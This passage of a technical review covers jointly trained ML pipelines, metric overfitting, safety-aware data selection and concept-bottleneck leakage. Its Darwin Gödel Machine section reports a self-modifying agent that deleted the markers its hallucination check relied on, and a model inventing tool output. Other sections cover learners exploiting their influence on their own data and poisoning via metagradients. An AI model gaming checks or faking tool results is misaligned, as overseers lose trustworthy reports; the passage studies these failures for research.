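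An untouched set removes this bias, but scores on a small one are still noisy. On BBH, metagradient selection beat LESS by 1.5 points, but with 920 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The lead on MMLU was smaller, but the standard error there is only about 0.4 points. Both comparisons are probably more precise than these standard errors suggest, because the two models answered the same questions. Even so, the BBH result is weak evidence that metagradient selection is better.

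DataRater is less exposed to this problem because its training drew about eight million held-out texts in total over 8,000 rounds, whereas the BBH search had 23 examples. The rater also scores each text from its content, so it cannot memorise which training examples happened to help.

A third set drawn from the same source as the other two can't detect every kind of overfitting. For example, a model trained on data selected to suit the format of BBH questions would also do well on new BBH questions. The DataComp competition offers a somewhat broader check, because 11 of its 38 tasks supplied no target examples for the metagradient but still counted towards the final score.

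### Stages that work only together

Joint training rewards the combined result, so a stage can come to depend on the peculiarities of its neighbours. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, studied this in ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged. The members work side by side instead of in a chain, which makes it easy to remove one and see what happens. The training loss was

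λ × (loss of the combined answer) + (1 − λ) × (average loss of the members)

so λ = 0 trains the members separately and λ = 1 trains them purely on the joint result. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Ensemble | Separate (λ = 0) | Mixed (λ = 0.5) | Joint (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 large networks | 17.8% | 18.8% | 22.1% |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
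| 16 smaller networks | 25.0% | 23.5% | 29.6% |

Purely joint training was worst in every row. One network came to dominate while the others barely developed, and it was already ahead after three passes through the data. Once one member fits the training examples well, little error remains for the others to learn from. Joint training did help when the members were too weak to perform well alone. With 256 tiny networks classifying pictures of clothing, separate training gave an error rate of 16.3%, and training with λ = 0.95 gave 10.3%.

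The tiny networks also became dependent on each other. After purely joint training, accuracy fell rapidly when Webb and colleagues removed some of them. With λ = 0.99, the full ensemble was just as accurate, and it stayed accurate with more than half of its members removed. If two networks' outputs only have to average 10, they can be 10 and 10 or −90 and 110, with the same joint loss. A small penalty on each member's own error favours 10 and 10, so either network can work without the other. Joint training can also weaken any safety argument that multiplies the parts' separate failure rates, because the parts may rely on each other to correct their mistakes.

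The same freedom exists in a chain. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by a, the next multiplies the result by b, and an input of 2 should give 4. Any pair with a × b = 2 is correct. One training run might end with a = 4 and b = 0.5, and another with a = 1 and b = 2. Both systems give 4, but combining the first stage from one run with the second stage from the other gives 16 or 1.

This makes jointly trained pipelines harder to maintain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) summed up the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". Separate training does not avoid it entirely, as shown by the improved depth network that made a car detector worse. But if a stage is trained to estimate distance in metres, its output still means the same thing after an update, whereas the meaning of a jointly trained stage's output may change with every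 update.

Jointly trained stages often depend on each other only partly. Prompts that GEPA tuned for one language model kept about three-quarters of their benefit with another, probably because both models read the same English. A team can measure the dependence by swapping in a stage from a second training run and checking how far the final score falls. If it falls a lot, the team could add a small loss for each stage's own output. The ensemble results suggest that this may make the stage easier to replace without reducing accuracy much.

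## What happens to safety when early stages are tuned to a metric?

Joint training improves what the final metric measures, and few metrics cover everything that engineers want. For example, a count of correct answers does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests or admits when it is guessing. Nothing in the optimisation prevents a change to the training data or prompts that raises the count but makes the model worse at either.

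Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Its usual wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a pipeline, each upstream choice that engineers optimise adds a way to raise the score without doing the task better. A retriever tuned on test questions might learn to find websites that reprint those questions with their answers. A data filter might learn to keep pages that share the test's format.

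Suppose engineers compare 40 versions of a pipeline and keep the one with the highest score. The versions differ in real quality and in how much the metric overstates it, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the winner scores about 3.1 points above average, and half of that, 1.5 points, is real. The engineers then tune another stage, which can inflate the score but not improve quality, and the standard deviation of the overstatement rises to 1.7 points. The best of 40 versions now scores 4.3 points above average, but only a quarter of that, 1.1 points, is real, so the chosen system is worse than before despite its higher score. A stage that can also improve real quality may still be worth tuning.

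A larger held-out set reduces overfitting but not this problem, because scoring new questions in the same way still overrates the same versions.

### A filter that learns from a wrong label

The one-parameter model used earlier to explain metagradients shows how an error in the metric reaches the training data. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the two training examples have targets 1 and −1 and weights of 0.5 each. The right answer is 1, so the second example is corrupt. This time the held-out label is also wrong (−1 instead of 1).

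The held-out loss now has slope 0 − (−1) = +1, so the metagradient is +1 for the good example and −1 for the corrupt one. An outer step of size 0.25 therefore moves weight from the good example to the corrupt one.

| Outer steps | Weight of good example | Weight of corrupt example | θ | Loss on the wrong label | Loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
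| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.75 | 0.03 | 1.53 |

The engineers can only see the loss on the wrong label, and its values are the same as when the label was right.

A few random errors in the held-out labels do much less harm than systematic ones. If a tenth of the labels are −1 and the rest are 1, their average is 0.8, and the search settles on a weight of 0.9 for the clean example and 0.1 for the corrupt one, which equals the error rate. But if every held-out label on one subject is wrong, the filter will favour corrupt examples on that subject.

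A property with no held-out examples has no influence on the filter. Suppose a training text makes the model better at chemistry questions but also more willing to explain how to make a poison. If the held-out set contains only chemistry questions, the metagradient reflects only the first effect, so the filter raises the text's weight.

### Making the test easier

Training could not change the wrong held-out label in that example, but a deployed system can change the data that engineers later use to judge it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose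 tastes are hard to guess. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

Krueger and his co-authors tested whether adding an outer loop would make a learner exploit this second route. Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can select for behaviour directly.

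In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all variation from the first number at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the present squared error and reduces the next step's squared error by the first number's whole variance. A learner that reduces only its present error should still predict zero for both.

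The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect.

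Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Learners trained with population-based training and a large population often failed, even though the loss and the rewards were the same. An agent that happened to cooperate had a higher reward when the outer loop compared scores, so it was copied. Larger populations made such an agent more likely to appear, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy it.

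The failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every step and so looked no further ahead than the learners did. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit. They found a related failure with no outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. So an outer loop makes this behaviour more likely but is not the only cause, and setting a learner to value only immediate reward does not reliably prevent it.

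The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training as an outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, the outer loop caused less change below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only a fairly capable learner can exploit its influence on users. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations change users, it shows that an outer loop can increase this effect but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

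The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the learner that gave up the reward. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

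Data filters such as DataRater learn from a fixed collection of held-out text, so their choices can't make the test easier. A search that depends on users' ratings lacks this protection. In Chen and colleagues' method for choosing data mixtures, for example, users rate a newly trained model in every round. A mixture whose model made users easier to please could win just as easily as one whose model gave better answers.

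### Editing the measurement

Some optimisers can change the code that the score depends on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent edits the tools and procedures around its language model, which stays fixed. In each round, the system takes a version of the agent from an archive, has it study its test logs and modify its code, then scores the new version on programming tasks.

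Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The best agent from this run also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a set in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The search had not used Polyglot, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting SWE-bench.

A separate run aimed instead to reduce invented tool use. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes claimed to have run a program and made up the output. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code insert special markers in the log each time the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. Once it had done that, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call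 to the model.

One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its line of development included attempts to delete invented tool output from the model's text. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the markers that the check relied on. Its instructions forbade this, and it had not solved the original problem.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the agent could still edit the code that contained the markers. The cheating version had the highest score in the run, so a team that automatically kept the best scorer would have chosen it. The archive at least lets people trace a suspicious score to the change that produced it.

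Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in their generated agents, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment if the benchmark omits safety. Their agent could not change the rules for choosing which versions to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives the optimiser more freedom to improve and more code through which it could affect its own score.

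### Side effects of choosing data for a task

Choosing data to improve one ability can change other behaviour, even without tampering. For example, DataRater gave low ratings to text in languages other than English, although nobody had designed it to favour English.

Customers often fine-tune a company's chatbot on data for their own tasks, which can also weaken its training to decline harmful requests. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues showing that this effect can be large even when the new data are harmless. Unsafe data can have a wider effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) discusses emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

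These findings concern data that people chose for a task. A learned filter that measures only task performance could have the same side effects, because it would not detect them. The side effects would be worse than with human selection if the most useful examples also tend to weaken refusals.

### Making safety the outer objective

SEAL puts safety into the outer objective of a bilevel search. Its intended user is a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company has a set of safe question-and-answer pairs, and it searches for weights on the customer's examples that solve

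minimise the average of ℓ(θ*(ω); safe example) over ω,
where θ*(ω) minimises Σ σᵢ(ω) × ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is one of the customer's examples, ℓ is the loss on an example, and the weights σᵢ are a softmax of the adjustable numbers ω. The method searches for weights such that a model trained on the weighted customer data still gives the safe answers.

Like *BLADE*, SEAL uses a penalty and compares each example's loss under two copies of the model. SEAL's first copy learns from both the safe data and the customer's data, and its second learns from the customer's data alone. SEAL lowers an example's weight if learning the safe answers has made that example harder to predict.

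To save memory, most of the experiments used only the first copy. This version lowers the weight of examples in proportion to their loss under the first copy, on the assumption that the second copy could predict every example almost perfectly. It may therefore also penalise difficult but harmless examples.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. They fine-tuned models on the 80% of examples with the highest weights. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mixture. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won on harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, where 50 means no difference. SafeInstr, an earlier method, adds safety examples that make up 2–3% of the training data.

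| Training data | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Merlinite-7B, harmful | Merlinite-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Whole mixture with SafeInstr | 64.5 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 53.6 |
| SEAL's 80% | 69.3 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 55.8 |
| SEAL's 80% with SafeInstr | 77.3 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 53.8 |

SEAL did clearly better than random selection on harmful requests and no worse on ordinary ones. SafeInstr, which requires no search, achieved much of SEAL's benefit on Llama and slightly more than SEAL on Merlinite.

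The test conditions also favoured SEAL. Ordinary instructions made up 80% of the mixture, so keeping 80% was the right cut-off for a selector that could tell the two kinds apart. The set of safe examples came from the same source as those ordinary instructions. A customer's real data is less likely to divide so neatly.

A further experiment with Merlinite varied the amount of data. Training on a random 80% improved safety by 5.0 points compared with using all the data, while training on SEAL's 80% improved it by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on which smaller model had learned the weights. With only 20% of the data, however, random selection improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by 14.5 or 14.2. A random fifth contains about the same share of unsafe examples as the full mixture, so the benefit must come mainly from fine-tuning less. At that size, SEAL did better on ordinary instructions,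 gaining 4.7 or 3.3 points against 2.9 for random selection. Learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours, and fine-tuning on a fifth of the data took three.

When the customer's data were already harmless, SEAL had little to remove. It beat standard fine-tuning by an average of 1.5 points across three tests, compared with 0.8 for random selection, but random selection did slightly better on harmful requests.

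### Removing dangerous knowledge

People can instead decide in advance what a filter should remove, then measure the effect on the trained model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) did this with text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Its filter sends documents containing at least two terms from a list to a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts. The filter does not learn from the final model's score.

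The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the last. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could. But they could still use dangerous information placed in their prompts. Circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no combination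 of defences withstood both further training and documents supplied in the prompt.

The choice of test mattered here too. Picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice benchmark for this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer without reading the question, and added the fill-in version. An automatic search aimed only at lowering the original score might have trained models to stop choosing long answers. But the test was not fully independent of the filter, because the listed terms came from documents collected for the same benchmark project.

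### Changing a model's tendencies

Filtering works less well against tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests, than against precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest that filtering removes precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency can emerge without any particular facts.

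The experiments of Tice and colleagues fit this explanation. To study how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, they trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on different data, reusing only that work's unfiltered baseline. Besides filtering out text about AI, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other.

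| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The fall to 6% on situations the documents did not cover is stronger evidence that the added text changed the model's tendencies.

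The difference persisted after further training on conversations and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of initial training gave much of the same benefit. Without the prompt, a model trained this way chose misaligned options 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout.

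One result shows how a search based only on finished models could go wrong. After further training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. An outer loop comparing these two finished models would have selected the training data with those documents added. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added such documents later, however, some versions stayed more misaligned.

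Alignment pretraining reduced the average score on seven capability tests by two to four points. The researchers suggest this happened partly because the makers of DCLM, the web text used for training, had tuned it heavily on four of the seven tests. The results support this explanation. For the model with good examples throughout, the average on those four tests fell from 59.8% to 52.5%, while the average on the other three fell from 35.3% to 34.3%. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But a filter tuned on those four tests would probably have rejected the documents that did most to reduce misaligned choices.

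The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues do not claim that the method makes a system safe. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so testing 40 candidate datasets would take about 800,000 hours. This is one reason to set such filters by judgement and check only a few of them.

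### Data that look clean

Keyword lists and classifiers assess a document by its content, but the content may not show how the document will affect a model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes acquired the obsession too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Gemma-3-4B.

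The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, traits may be less likely to pass this way when engineers train all of a model's weights. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A bilevel filter could in principle detect such data, because it measures an example's effect on a model rather than its content. But its held-out set would need questions that reveal the trait, so engineers would have to suspect the trait first. An attacker could also use metagradients to design harmful training data, as Engstrom and colleagues did to make an image classifier less accurate.

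## Can people still tell what each stage does?

People may misread a jointly trained stage's output even when the pipeline works perfectly, because the output can change meaning whenever the next stage adapts to it. For example, if a perception stage switched from outputting the distance to the car ahead in metres to outputting 100 minus that distance, the planner could adjust and make the same decisions. But an engineer who still read the number as a distance would think a car 5 metres away was 95 metres away. A stage can also drop details that the final metric doesn't need, or add details that its label doesn't cover.

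MuZero, a program that plays board and video games, shows how little the intermediate output has to resemble what people expect. Its predecessor AlphaZero looked ahead by applying the real rules of chess or Go, so every position in its search was a possible board. MuZero searches with a learned model instead, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. One function turns the board into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts the next hidden state and the reward after a move, and a third estimates which moves are promising and who will win. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the hidden state need not match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to redraw the board.

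*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) converted these hidden states back into boards and found that the boards were not always accurate. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, MuZero's search continued past the end of the game, where the hidden states decoded to blurry boards. MuZero's estimates of who would win stayed accurate unless the search went too far past the end, and it still played at a superhuman level. Someone who read the hidden states as a forecast of the board would therefore sometimes be wrong, even though researchers call this kind of model a world model.

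### Giving the intermediate output a name

One way to keep a stage readable is to train it on labels for its own output as well. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two stages. Write g for the stage that predicts concepts c from an image x, f for the stage that predicts the label y, and L_C and L_Y for their losses:

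independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)
sequential: g as above, then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)
joint: f and g minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c)]

In independent training, f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from g's predicted concepts, including the mistakes, but g never learns from the label. Joint training trains g on the label as well as the concepts, and λ sets the weight given to the concepts. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network trained only on the label.

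The tests used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and a severity grade from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors. For the network trained only on the label, the concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple model fitted afterwards to recover the concepts from the network's internal signals.

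| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Label only | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On X-rays, naming the concepts did not reduce accuracy. On birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two schemes lost, and its concept predictions were slightly more accurate. The concept result is less reassuring than it looks, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognised the species by any means could therefore also get the concepts right.

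The main attraction of these models is that a person can correct them. If a radiologist sees that what the model marked as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept and the model will update the grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were correct, the independent model did best, because its second stage had trained on true values.

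However, giving the true concepts to a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly increased its error, so its second stage must have relied on something other than the concepts. Koh and colleagues chose the same weight for birds after searching for high accuracy on both labels and concepts, so a weight that keeps the concepts meaningful on one task can be too low on another.

### How one score can carry two messages

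Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, but its named concepts, such as "black wings", are the same for both birds. The first stage scores "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both answers are correct if any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", but the second stage can still use the difference between them to separate the birds. It can convert the scores to log-odds (2.31 and 3.48), subtract 2.9, multiply by 5 and apply a logistic curve. The resulting probability of "raven" is about 5% for the crow and 95% for the raven.

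Joint training finds this code because it lowers the label loss much more than it raises the concept loss. The average label loss falls from 0.69, when the model can do no better than chance, to about 0.05. The concept score for crows gets slightly worse, which adds an average of 0.03 to the concept loss. The code therefore lowers the total loss at any λ below about 20. At a higher λ, training could narrow the gap between the two scores and make the second stage more sensitive to it.

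This extra information is called leakage, and it makes corrections unsafe. If an expert confirms that the crow has black wings and the software raises the score to 0.99, the model will call the bird a raven. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) summarises the usual trade-off: joint training often gives the most accurate labels, but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings, while independent training keeps the meanings but tends to be less accurate.

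### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect such a code, since both scores count as correct. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much the predicted concept and the true concept each reveal about the label:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the birds are crows and half are ravens, H(y) is one bit. The true concept is "yes" for every bird, so it gives no information about the species, but the predicted score identifies the species exactly, so leakage is 1, the highest possible value. A second measure does the same for the information each concept gives about the other concepts.

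The paper includes pairs of models that look identical on ordinary tests. In one pair, trained on computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and label accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 was as accurate as a second stage trained on true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short of that accuracy. The leakage measures differed clearly between the two models.

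Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first measure and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the measure accounts for between about a quarter and 70% of the variation. The correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets. The measure works better as a warning sign than as a substitute for testing corrections directly.

Parisini and colleagues also used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher when λ was low and when the concept format could represent more than a yes or no. It was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was too simple for the true relationship between concepts and label. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10 the models often learned the task badly.

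Concept embedding models, a popular design that represents each concept as a vector, have drawn particular criticism. Earlier experiments removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from such a model with almost no change in its accuracy, so its predictions can't have depended mainly on the named concepts.

A related measure, from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, asks what the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true ones:

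leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The two measures can disagree. If the score for "black wings" also reveals whether the bird has a long tail, and "long tail" is another named concept, the first measure may count this as leakage about the label, but the second will not, because the true concepts already include tail length. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets. In mostly synthetic tests, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in. It was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and it depended on the type of classifier.

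### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how the objective is written. The concept loss requires each intermediate value to contain all the information about its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the extreme, the number labelled "black wings" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

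Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to training. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the intermediate value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The log-odds of 2.31 for crows and 3.48 for ravens would both move towards 3, closing the gap between them. The method also adds random noise to the intermediate values, which makes small gaps harder to use. Corrections are simpler too, because engineers can insert +3 to mean "certainly yes". In an ordinary model, they usually insert a high value taken from the training data, because the log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and correct than the alternatives. The label loss can still push values away from +3 and −3, so the third term needs enough weight to counteract it.

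A stricter option is to train the stages independently and round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models. Rounding alone gives weaker protection. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage even through rounded concepts. If the label can influence the first stage, training may also favour a false "yes" for a concept when that helps predict the label.

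Training the stages one at a time does not guarantee readable concepts either. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines recent models that start from a large pre-trained image network. A matrix W_c converts the network's output v into concept scores, and another matrix, W_f, converts those scores into labels. The result is W_f W_c v. Because W_f W_c is itself a single matrix, a pipeline with enough concepts can do whatever a direct classifier could, regardless of what the concepts are called.

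Models whose concepts were replaced with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with terms from Roman law still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set with 100 categories. In this case the first stage never learned from the label. It passed on nearly everything in the image, and the second stage learned to decode that information.

Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer into the first stage so that the matrices can't merge, and report that accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts. This doesn't rule out leakage, since the models of Koh and colleagues also had non-linear first stages and could still leak information. The substitution test is useful for any design, because if accuracy stays the same when nonsense replaces the concepts, the concepts explain nothing about the prediction.

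### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. Few real datasets include every concept a task needs, and a model without leakage can't use information that the dataset's concepts leave out. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3%.

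He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must hold the information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must sit in the part that people can edit. To encourage this, he adds a loss for the label when all the concepts have their true values:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with its concepts set to c), y)

In the crow example, this loss would penalise the model for encoding the species in the "black wings" score, because setting the score to its true value removes the information that distinguishes the species. The model would have to store that information in the unnamed values, which a correction doesn't change.

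With a strong weight on this loss, correcting concepts raised the hybrid model's accuracy. Its scores also separated present from absent concepts almost as well as the independent model's (93.7% against 93.9%, where 50% is chance). Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for identifying a species. On average, the hybrid and independent models had 4.3 of the five in common, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models with different random starts. Without the extra loss, the hybrid and independent models shared 2.0.

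These results undermine the claim that leakage always makes corrections fail, but they are weaker evidence that people can understand the model's predictions. Five large weights can match even when hundreds of smaller ones decide the close cases, and the hybrid's 26-point lead shows that its unnamed values often change the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any explanation based on an incomplete list is partial. Both models do give partial accounts of birds, but concept scores alone are enough to recompute the independent model's prediction exactly, which is not true of the hybrid.

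Whether the hybrid is the better choice depends on the use. It is better for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and an easy way to give hints. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If that information leaks into a concept score, a clinician can't check it or safely correct the score. Moving the information to an unnamed value would make the correction safer, but the clinician still couldn't check it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading patterns and may make corrections fail on unfamiliar data.

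Koh and colleagues tested what happens when backgrounds no longer predict bird species. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The network trained only on species labels got 62.7% of the birds wrong. The joint and independent models both got 48.2% wrong, so in this test the concept labels reduced errors and joint training did not increase them.

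### Selectors that encode the answer

Another way to make a prediction understandable is to show which parts of the input it depends on. A selector processes the whole input and picks a few parts, such as pixels in a scan or sentences in a review, and a predictor must answer from those parts alone. Selected text is often called a rationale. If the predictor does well, the selected parts seem to explain the answer.

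In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that this inference fails when the two stages learn together. They trained an existing method, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel of each image, and it was right 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value contains too little information for that, but the selector can recognise the digit itself and encode it in the pixel's position, picking one place for a 3 and another for a 7. The predictor then only has to learn which position goes with which digit. Ten positions are enough, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. The same could happen with text, if a selector picked a comma in every favourable review and a full stop in every bad one.

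The training objective encourages this because it rewards accuracy and penalises the number of parts shown. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer, and there are no fewer parts than possible answers, the best jointly trained solution shows at most one part.

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit the most important fact. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which of the two to show. The predictor then infers the troponin result from which one it receives, and the explanation leaves out the blood test.

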